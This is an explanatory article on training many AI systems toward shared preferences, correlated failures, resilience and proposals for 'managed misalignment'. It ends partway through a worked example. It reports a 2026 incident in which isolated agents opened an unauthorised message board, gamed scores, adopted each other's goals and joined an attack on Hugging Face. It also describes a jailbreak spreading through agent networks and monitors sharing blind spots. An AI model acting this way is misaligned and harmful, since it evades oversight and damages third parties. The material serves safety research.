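# Aligning many AI systems to the same user preferences: diversity, shared failures and resilience

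## What a common target, diversity and resilience mean here

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A model trained only this way makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in large part on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Several companies do this at once, for much the same public and with similar ideas of a good answer. To that extent their systems have a common target, which means that many AI systems are trained toward the same preferences or values.

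Aligning many AI systems to the same preferences is mostly good for a single user, since any of the assistants will probably answer in a way that people like. But systems that learn to please the same raters may also learn the same mistakes, so when one gets something wrong, the others may fail to catch it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of networks of AI agents. Researchers disagree about whether preference training has this effect, how much harm would follow, and what users would have to give up to avoid it. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because people who complain that AI systems are too alike can mean at least four different things.

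### How preference training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model's output with that of a version trained further. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

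The classic method for turning a language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to prompts and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number, which estimates how good the answer will seem to a rater. In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

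A reward model only approximates what people like, so an assistant trained hard enough to maximize its score will find bad answers that score well. Developers therefore reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the assistant moves further from the model it started as. The weight they give this penalty varies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes the same arrangement of paired comparisons, a learned score and a penalty for drift, but with a penalty so small that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

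Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. It makes the answer raters chose more likely relative to the one they rejected, while again keeping the assistant close to the starting model. RLHF and DPO are the main methods of preference training, and both can use another AI model in place of human raters.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and did not claim that it followed "human values" in general. They also found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the model's outputs about as much as those who had. This is weak evidence that the preferences were less specific to one set of raters than they might have been.

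Preference training is also a smaller part of training than it used to be. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He says the preference stage largely concerns style and subtle likes that are hard to quantify, though he does not think style is trivial. The rest of their training may therefore make two systems differ even when they share a preference target. It may also make systems with different targets alike, because both learned from the same web pages.

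### How a target comes to be common

The simplest case of a common target is many copies of one model. Copying software costs almost nothing, and as Hammond and colleagues point out, developers can spread the huge cost of training over millions of running instances. If a thousand firms use one model to screen job applications, their copies share the same target and the same weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The copies differ only in their instructions, the material they are given and the randomness in how the model picks words.

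Models from one developer are a looser case of a common target. A company may sell several sizes of model at once and replace them often. Their weights differ, but they probably share training text, raters and company rules about good behaviour.

Different developers share no weights and mostly employ their own raters, but their targets can still become similar. Some train on the same public data. Lambert recounts that UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by an AI model, was for a long time the standard choice for preference training in open recipes. Developers also measure their models on Arena, a platform where users compare answers from anonymous models. And some train on one another's output. Some of the examples that taught Tülu 3 to follow instructions, for instance, came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

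The extent to which different developers share a target is therefore a matter of degree, and an argument about copies of one model needs further evidence before it applies to rival companies' models. A hospital worried about depending on one model can buy a second from another company. This helps if the problem comes from using copies of the same model, but it may do little if the problem comes from the ratings that every company is trying to improve.

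### Four things that diversity can mean

Suppose a patient asks several assistants whether two common medicines are safe to take together, when they are not. If one says yes in a bulleted list and another says yes in a friendly paragraph, the difference in wording doesn't help the patient, because both make the same error. Diversity of errors would mean that one said yes and the other no, giving a patient who asked both a reason to look further. Diversity of values or goals can lead assistants to respond differently even when they have the facts right. One may explain the risk frankly, while another that puts more weight on caution sends the patient to a pharmacist. Diversity of design means differences in how the systems were made and what they consist of, such as the company, the training text, or a drug database that only one of them can consult.

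Any of these can vary while another stays the same. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, note that two models can reach answers with similar meanings by different processes, and can also share a process but give answers with different meanings. Across the 38 models they examined, the distance in meaning between two models' answers did not by itself reliably predict whether the two would fail together on other tests. They add that using different providers does not guarantee independent failures either, since models from separate companies still pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

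Systems can share a goal and still make mistakes on different questions. Systems with opposed goals can also rely on the same false fact. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) varied only the goal. They simulated a betting market in which every trader was a copy of one small model, and instructed some copies to bet on the truth and others to bet against it. The honest and malicious traders tended to be wrong on opposite questions, even though they were all the same model.

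Varied wording is therefore not evidence that systems make independent errors. Likewise, people who propose giving systems different values so that their errors will differ need to argue separately that it would have this effect.

### Resilience, and backups that fail together

The term "resilience" comes largely from ecology. An ecosystem is resilient if it can absorb a disturbance, reorganise and keep essentially the same function and structure. *Integrated hypothesis of dental caries and periodontal diseases* applies this definition to the bacteria of the mouth. For AI, the equivalent of the ecosystem is the whole population of systems together with the people who depend on it. System-level robustness is how well this combination keeps working when some of the systems fail. It depends on more than the reliability of each system, so a population can be robust even if its members fail fairly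 often. A population whose members rarely fail can still be fragile if they all fail on the same day.

Someone with an early flight sets two alarm clocks, both plugged into the wall. If one clock breaks, the other still rings, but if the power fails overnight, neither rings. A wind-up clock would be a better backup, even if it were less accurate, because it would still ring without power.

The wind-up clock adds response diversity, a term ecologists took from *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003). It means variation in how components that do the same job react to the same disturbance. If several species in a lake do the same job and have similar traits, a disturbance will affect them all alike. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* explains that response diversity and resilience are then both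 low, however many species there are. Walker, Crepin and colleagues (2023) compare response diversity to an investor's mixed portfolio and argue that people must now deliberately design for it in areas such as transport, public health and food production.

Tieman and Markou distinguish response diversity from functional diversity, which is variety in the jobs being done. A translation model and a coding model let an office do more kinds of work, but neither can cover for the other. Two models that check the same contract can cover for each other if they miss different clauses. Response diversity protects only against particular disturbances. The mains clock and the wind-up clock respond differently to a power cut, but both will go off at the wrong time if their owner sets them for seven in the evening instead of the morning.

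### Counting independent systems

How much protection ten AI systems give depends on how much their errors overlap. The error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, computes it in the usual way. Each system gets a record with a 1 for every question it answers wrongly and a 0 for every other question, and ρ is the correlation between two systems' records. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two systems make errors on exactly the same questions.

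Correlated failure means that several systems fail on the same occasion more often than they would if they were independent. If two systems each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 9 questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, both will be wrong on about 17, and at ρ = 0.7 on about 24, so most of the questions one system misses, the other misses too. Each system's accuracy is the same in all three cases, because correlation changes how failures cluster but not their average number. With ten such systems, there are three wrong answers per question on average at any ρ, but at ρ = 0.7 there will be many questions that no system gets wrong and a fair number that nearly all of them do.

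The effective number of independent systems, N_eff, turns ρ into a headcount. It is the number of independent systems that would carry as much information as N correlated ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, and Begin and colleagues trace it to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish. A pollster learns less about a country from interviewing ten neighbours than ten strangers, because neighbours resemble each other. If each of N estimates has an error of variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). N_eff is the number of independent estimates whose average would have this same variance.

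Begin and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.7 between copies of one model and about 0.4 between models of different families. For ten systems at ρ = 0.7, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so N_eff is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. At ρ = 0.4, the denominator is 4.6 and N_eff is about 2.2.

Adding systems hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but never turns negative, so N_eff rises towards 1/ρ without passing it.

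| Number of systems | N_eff at ρ = 0.1 | N_eff at ρ = 0.4 | N_eff at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ceiling, 1/ρ | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Three systems at ρ = 0.1 are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of systems at ρ = 0.4 can be worth more than that. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the upper limits on this number tend to be low. The same arithmetic applies when developers let a panel of models vote. In *SynthAVE* (2026), for example, 21 automated judges of product labels for online shops amounted to about 2.6 effective votes.

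The formula for N_eff assumes that all pairs of systems are about equally correlated, which may not hold in a population that mixes copies, related models and competing models. N_eff also describes what someone gains by pooling answers from several systems, but most users consult only one. ρ also doesn't show why systems fail together. Two systems may do so because they were trained similarly or because some questions are hard for every system. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the observed agreement with a null model, which is an assumed pattern of agreement between independent systems.

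### Four positions on the common target

Some researchers argue that aligning AI systems to the same preferences makes them weaker as a group, because they come to share mistakes that none of them can catch. Advocates of managed misalignment want AI systems to keep different goals so that they check and counterbalance one another. Others consider a shared target harmless or even preferable, arguing that a good target improves every system and that conflicting goals create their own dangers. Supporters of pluralistic alignment want to replace a single average target with many, aligning AI systems to the values of different people or groups.

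## The case that a common target makes failures common

The worry about a common target comes down to four premises:

1. Developers train many AI systems towards the same preferences.
2. This training makes the systems alike.
3. Systems that are alike tend to fail on the same occasions.
4. Failures that come together do more harm than the same number of failures spread out.

If all four are true, people would be safer with systems that were just as reliable but had different targets.

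Researchers can test the premises about training, likeness and joint failure by finding out what developers train on, comparing models' answers and measuring the error correlation ρ. Testing the models can't show how much harm joint failures do, because that depends on the setting. If ten hospitals lose their patient records at the same moment, the result is much worse than if they lose them one at a time, whereas ten recipe apps that suggest too much salt do no more harm on the same evening than on different ones.

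The argument also requires the systems to be alike in their errors, since a shared tone or style is little evidence that they will fail together. The preferences themselves must somehow produce these shared errors, and one plausible way is through what raters overlook. Suppose raters at several companies like confident answers about tax and rarely check the sums. Each company's training would then reward confident answers that contain the same common mistake, even if the companies had no data or code in common.

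### Ten systems that each fail 1% of the time

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to sort incoming patients by urgency, and each system fails on 1% of days. The expected number of failures per day is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether or not the failures are related.

If the ten systems are identical, all ten fail on 1% of days and none fail on the other 99%. If each fails independently on 1% of days, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. On nearly all of those days only one system fails. Two or more fail on about 0.4% of all days.

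Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of systems that fail, k:

| Harm on a day when k systems fail | Expected harm, identical systems | Expected harm, independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| k² | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 1 if all ten fail, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 1 if any system fails, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.096 |

When the system at one of ten hospitals fails, ambulances can take patients to another hospital, but when all ten fail at once, there is nowhere to take them, so the harm is far more than ten times as great. Critics of a common target have this kind of case in mind, and identical systems do much worse in it than diverse ones.

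Suppose ten assistants each wrongly comply with 1% of requests for instructions for making a poison. Someone who wants the instructions can ask all ten and needs only one to comply. The attempt succeeds 1% of the time if the assistants are identical and 9.6% of the time if they fail independently, so variety makes people less safe here.

For a given failure rate, identical systems are the worst arrangement if each additional failure adds more harm than the one before, and the best if each adds less. If every failure adds the same amount of harm, correlation doesn't change the expected harm, but it still concentrates failures into fewer, worse days.

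Real systems are neither identical nor independent. For N systems that each fail with probability p, the expected value of k² is

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) + (Np)²

With ten systems and p = 0.01, this comes to 0.47 at ρ = 0.4, roughly the value of ρ that Begin and colleagues measured between models of different families. It rises to 0.73 at ρ = 0.7, their figure for copies of one model. So hospitals that bought from different developers would expect less harm than hospitals that all bought the same model, but still over four times as much as hospitals with independent systems.

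All this assumes a fixed failure rate, but a common target might change it. If training towards the same preferences cut each system's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, ten identical systems would have an expected k² of 0.1, slightly less than the 0.11 for ten independent systems at the old rate. A tenfold improvement is a lot to expect from a change of training target, but the calculation shows that we can't tell from correlation alone whether a common target is harmful.

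### When one system checks another

Joint failure also does harm when people use one AI system to check another. Suppose the checker overlooks exactly the mistakes it would have made itself. If both systems fail at rate p and their failures have correlation ρ, the checker misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the other system's mistakes. At p = 0.01, an independent checker misses 1% of them, a checker with ρ = 0.4 misses about 41%, one with ρ = 0.7 misses about 70%, and an identical checker misses them all.

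The assumption is pessimistic, since a model, like a person, may catch its own mistake on a second reading. But it shows why critics care about correlated failures even when each one does modest harm. Tieman and Markou connect the problem with defence in depth, the practice of layering several safeguards, which is reliable only if the safeguards fail under different conditions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs, so that the spare ones provide no backup. It calls such sameness the status quo, because making agents different takes resources and gives up the easier maintenance and greater predictability of a standard model.

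Adding more checkers of the same kind helps only up to a point. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of AI monitors that watch a financial system for trouble and share a foundation model, a large general model on which developers build many products. Each monitor makes some errors of its own, which tend to cancel out when the operator combines the monitors' reports. But they all tend to miss the same kind of trouble, and combining their reports doesn't cancel this shared error. This limits the benefit of adding monitors, just as N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. In the paper's model, only monitors that observe the system in different ways can remove the limit.

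The result is mathematical, so how well it applies to real monitors depends on how strongly their errors correlate. In the mathematical model, the blind spot comes from the shared foundation model. The result would apply equally to a blind spot that came from shared preferences, but it gives no reason to think that preferences cause one.

### The insurance hypothesis

Yachi and Loreau (1999) formalized the ecological case for variety as the insurance hypothesis in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Productivity in a Fluctuating Environment*. In their mathematical model of an ecosystem whose species respond differently to changing conditions, adding species could make total growth vary less over time, because some species often grew well in years when others grew poorly. It could also raise average growth, because the species best suited to each year's conditions contributed more of the total. Both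 benefits depend on response diversity, so adding species that all respond the same way provides no insurance.

Populations of AI systems mostly lack the mechanism that makes this insurance work. When drought weakens one grass, another spreads into the space without anyone arranging it. A person whose assistant gives a wrong answer often can't tell, and so has no reason to try a different assistant. Growth in one species can also make up for lost growth in another, whereas a correct answer for one patient doesn't help another patient who received a wrong one. The insurance would work better for failures that users can see, such as an assistant that stops responding, because they could then switch.

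Sameness also has an advantage in AI that it doesn't have in a species of grass, because a developer that finds a fault in a model it hosts can replace every copy. If twenty developers' models each have a different fault, each developer has to find and repair its own.

### Banks that all spread their risks

The economist Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May applied similar reasoning to the financial crisis of 2008. In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011) they argued that a choice that makes each bank safer can make the banking system more dangerous. A bank lowers its own risk by holding many kinds of asset. But if every bank does this, they all end up holding much the same mixture, and a shock large enough to sink one of them may sink them all. Likewise, a firm that picks the best-rated AI system makes a sensible choice for itself, whatever happens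 when every other firm picks it too. (Kleinberg and Raghavan later proved that employers who share a more accurate hiring algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even without a shock.)

Banks also harm one another directly. They owe one another money, so when one fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. A failing bank that sells its assets in a hurry also lowers their price for every other bank that holds them. Two patients who get the same wrong answer from the same assistant don't make each other worse off unless they compete for something scarce, such as a hospital bed. Without that competition, their harms add up, as in the first row of the table.

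The comparison with banks fits better when AI systems trade or communicate with one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines language-model agents in financial markets. When the information around them was adversarial, the agents failed together. Their tracking error (how far a result strays from what it should follow) was five to seven times as large as noise alone would produce. Using models from more companies would not have addressed the main cause, because two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. This supports the premise that joint failures do harm in markets, but it points to capability, rather than a shared preference target, as a reason systems become alike.

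Failures can also spread through messages between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million AI agents that can read images. A single doctored image could set off instructions that passed from agent to agent and overrode their safeguards. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, for example, reaching a million would take about 20 steps. An attack like this requires each agent to be vulnerable to the same trick, which is more likely if they all run on one model.

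Failures in a network can also grow through accumulated errors rather than correlation. Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, as each rewrite lost or distorted a little more of the original. They used the same model at every step, so the experiment can't show whether a chain of different models would have preserved more of the facts.

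### Few models, or shared preferences

Hammond and colleagues attribute the homogeneity of AI agents mainly to cost. Few organisations can afford to build a leading model, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. A flaw, security hole or bias in one of these models then reaches everything built on it. Overlapping training data could make this worse, as could training models on other models' output. They add that new developers had very recently produced leading models more cheaply. If that continued, it would weaken the trend towards homogeneity.

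This explanation does not involve shared preferences. Hammond and colleagues do observe that models can take on human biases from human feedback, as they can from human writing. A common target could produce common errors in this way, though biases from human writing would be there without any preference training. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to the full argument. It lists RLHF, along with similar architecture and overlapping data, as a reason why even different base models share biases. But listing RLHF among plausible causes does not show how much it contributes.

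The cause of shared failures matters because buying from several developers adds little protection if they all train their models towards the same ratings. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a wider range of agents and underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour, and introducing new models and updates gradually. Gradual release helps whatever the cause, because a fault reaches a few users before it reaches everyone.

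*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers consider how failures might correlate across shared components, and that they test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Such tests could reveal a joint failure even if its source is unknown. Advice about varying the systems' goals is harder to find. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats whether networks of agents should reward diverse objectives to guard against correlated failures as an open research question.

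### Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from models, simulations and controlled experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but adds that there is still limited evidence of this in deployed systems. The report came out in February 2026, before the best-documented case of many agents going wrong at once.

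In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

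About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The incident shows that copies of one model can go wrong together in large numbers, and that having many copies does not mean some will restrain the others.

It is weaker evidence of how similar the copies were to begin with. The agents read one another's messages, gave one another assignments and sometimes pressured one another. Part of the joint failure therefore spread from agent to agent and might not have occurred among the same copies working alone. The agents were also in similar situations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved.

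The incident also does not test preference training, because there was no comparison group of agents trained towards different preferences. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed: cheating to obtain a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It linked the cheating and the communication to reinforcement learning on tasks, and did not name a shared preference target as a cause.

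Developers have reason to worry about shared failures among copies of their own models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its general-access Claude models to have, gives every copy of those models a common target. It notes that copies of the same model generation share their weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also acknowledges that training could give a version of Claude harmful values or mistaken views, and stresses that people must be able to find and correct such flaws before they spread. For this reason it asks Claude to put support for human oversight above its other values.

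This makes human correction the main safeguard against a flaw that all the copies share, and correction takes time. In the July incident, the agents set up their message board on 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, a week after the agents gained access to many of Hugging Face's production credentials.

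## The case for divergent systems that check one another

Other AI systems might catch a fault faster than people do, but only if they don't share it. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) build a safety strategy on this idea in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue that nobody can fully align a sufficiently general AI system with human interests, so people should keep many systems whose goals partly differ and let each restrain the others. They call this managed misalignment.

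### Competing agents with no one in charge

Under this proposal, developers deliberately give agents different objective functions, the quantities they try to maximise. One agent might aim for the best total outcome, another might follow certain rules whatever the outcome, and others might seek truth or novelty. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call this design "agentic neurodivergence". The term excludes random variation, such as one model wording its answer differently each time.

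Suppose a city asks several agents to plan its water supply. One that maximises economic output proposes damming a river. A second objects because it gives weight to wildlife, and a third objects because people live in the valley and it has strict rules about consent. The city may not get the best plan by anyone's standard, but no agent gets its most extreme plan. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a statement from the senior author's university, describes the aim as having agents partly aligned with different human values compete and cooperate, so that if one starts to do harm, the others counterbalance it.

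Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't want a central AI to coordinate the systems, since the coordinator would be one more agent that nobody could fully control. They claim to have proved mathematically that full alignment is impossible, and they offer managed misalignment as a fallback.

### From undecidability to inevitable misalignment

The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to alignment. Suppose someone had a verifier that could determine from any AI model's code whether all the model's outputs were acceptable. A programmer could then write a model that runs the verifier on its own code, then produces unacceptable outputs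 if the verdict is "aligned" and only acceptable ones if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong about this model either way, so no verifier can be right about every model.

In their *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues prove a related result, that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent "converges", meaning that its answer to each input eventually stops changing. They imagine an agent that simulates another program, keeps changing its answers while the simulation runs, and gives a constant answer once the simulation stops. This agent converges exactly when the simulated program halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether an agent converges would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

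The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) sets out in detail a further argument, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Any consistent set of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to the preprint, a general AI will run into such statements and have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. A second system built to constrain it would have the same weakness, and so would a third built to constrain the second. Weaker rules, such as Presburger arithmetic (whole numbers with addition but no multiplication), avoid the problem, but the preprint describes them as too limited for general intelligence.

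The halting and incompleteness results are sound, but they don't show that misalignment is inevitable. Undecidability means that no procedure can correctly sort all agents into aligned and misaligned. Inevitable misalignment would mean that every sufficiently general agent is misaligned, and an agent can be perfectly well behaved even if no universal test exists to confirm it.

Convergence is also different from alignment. An agent can converge on always giving the same harmful advice, or alternate forever between two good recipes without converging. Unpredictable behavior isn't necessarily harmful either. Nobody can predict the next move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can guarantee that the move will be legal.

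Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also apply the proof to relations between AI systems. They reason that if nobody can force AI systems to agree with humans, nobody can force them to agree with one another either, so people will be able to find AI allies against a harmful system. This argument has the same gap, because all the agents may still agree even if nobody can guarantee it, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face. Moreover, a population of agents running on computers is itself a large program, so if undecidability means that no one can trust a single agent, no one can trust the population to stay in balance either.

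### Verifying one system at a time

The main objection to the proof predates it and was a reply to an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that developers need to verify only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, and have even proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

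Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER replied that developers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could also run any program, but this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle.

Melo and colleagues agree that no general test for alignment exists, but conclude that developers should build guarantees in from the start. If every component provably has some property, and every way of joining components preserves it, then whatever developers build from them will have it too. In the simplest version, a "judge" function checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any that fails with a harmless default, so everything leaving the system passes the judge, however the model works inside.

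Melo and colleagues name several limits of the filter. Someone has to write a judge that captures what people want, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The default answers may make the system less useful. A language model that runs in a loop, as agents do, may never finish, leaving no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee by capping the number of steps. Checking a model in advance instead of filtering its outputs is possible in principle but hopeless in practice if it means trying every input. A 40-character prompt takes up 320 bits, which allows 2³²⁰ possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

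Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues come closest to answering this objection when they argue from Presburger arithmetic that a system simple enough to predict is too simple to be general. This counts against simplifying the whole system, but a filter restricts only the model's output and leaves the model as capable as before. The regress of supervisors also stops if the last supervisor is simple enough to verify. A rule against payments over £100 is simple enough, but a rule against misleading advice is not.

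Most people would accept much less than proof that an AI system is reliable. The OpEdNews opinion piece *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* points out that banks run on software without explicit guarantees, but argues that a failure of AI could spread much further. That is a reason to demand more reliability from AI than from banking software, but it doesn't suggest that such reliability is unattainable.

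A better argument for expecting some misalignment is practical. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that AI agents with general intelligence will meet situations nobody foresaw and that their values may change as they learn. CSER also acknowledges that complex systems may be hard to predict in practice. If developers will sometimes fail, then with or without an impossibility proof, it makes sense to have other systems ready to catch the failures.

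The practical argument can't support the stronger claim by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues that attempts to enforce uniform alignment are futile. If alignment comes in degrees, improving each system and having systems check one another can both reduce the risk. Experiments are needed to measure how much each contributes.

### Ten debates with provocateurs

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having language models debate ten ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming, whether to allow euthanasia in any case of suffering, and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation".

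The researchers ran the debates in two set-ups. The first used models they classed as proprietary, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok and Meta's LLaMA. A human expert in AI ethics joined in and tried to change the models' positions, for instance by questioning whether human life has intrinsic value. The second used open models, which anyone can download and run, with two of them assigned to provoke the rest. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against human-centred values, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions, such as having AI govern society to enforce ecological balance.

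The agents took turns and could remember the last ten comments. The AI provocateurs stepped in about 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or once the agents began to repeat themselves. The debates produced 1,029 comments in all.

The researchers gave each comment a stability score to detect changes of opinion. The score put a weight of 0.4 on how close the comment's meaning was to the recent conversation, 0.3 on how little its complexity had changed and 0.3 on how little its emotional tone had changed. They counted a sharp enough drop in the score as a change of opinion. They used two more scores to attribute the change to a provocateur if it came soon after a provocative comment with a similar meaning, or if it tracked shifts in the provocateur's own comments.

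The two groups behaved very differently:

| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two AI models |
| Clusters of meaning, at the peak | 5 | Over 12 |
| Change in meaning between comments (0.3 or more counts as significant) | Mostly under 0.4 | Up to 1.0 |
| Changes of opinion | Few | Many |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are stable but show "more limited controllability", while open models are more diverse and therefore form a more resilient ecosystem. (The abstract of the 2025 preprint had called closed systems "more steerable", but the journal's wording fits the sparse changes of opinion better.)

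The comparison can't show that openness caused the difference, because the groups also differed in their models, in the number of provocateurs, and in whether the provocateur was a human or an AI. The supplement attributes some of the open models' variability to their having two provocateurs instead of one. The provocateurs' own comments probably also raised the cluster count. It is also unclear how models were classified as open or proprietary. LLaMA, the most easily swayed of the "proprietary" models, also appears in the supplement's list of open models, while Mistral-OpenOrca, one of the two AI provocateurs, is missing from that list.

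The stability score tracks opinion only roughly, because it compares a comment's meaning with the recent conversation. An agent that keeps its view while the others drift can therefore look less stable than one that drifts with them. The complexity measure splits the text into four-bit blocks, of which there are only 16 kinds, so it probably reflects a comment's length more than the depth of its argument. The researchers checked the scores against a sample of debates themselves, without outside raters.

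Even with perfect measures, a debate about opinions would be a weak proxy for safety, because the agents in these debates could not do any damage and did not have to stop one another from doing any. The models are also several generations behind those in use in late 2026, and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, was small even for its time.

The results may even count against the proposal. In the open group, the provocateurs led other models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments. An agent that gives way to a provocateur is a poor check on a harmful one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see an advantage in this flexibility, because people or other agents could persuade a misaligned system to change, while a rigid one would resist correction. That is plausible, but testing it would require trying to correct a model that starts out misaligned. In these debates, the provocateurs only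 pushed models away from alignment.

### Five agents and a shared cause

The supplement also claims that if agents have orthogonal objectives, meaning unrelated ones, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows.

If five agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful and their failures are independent, the chance that all five turn harmful is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But unrelated goals don't make failures independent. If an agent that writes poetry and an agent that schedules lorries run on software with the same security hole, one attacker can take over both.

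Suppose there is a 2% chance of some shared cause that turns every agent harmful at once. Call this chance c, and let q be the chance that an agent turns harmful when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all n agents turn harmful is then

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

To keep each agent's overall risk at 10%, q must be about 8.2%. The results are:

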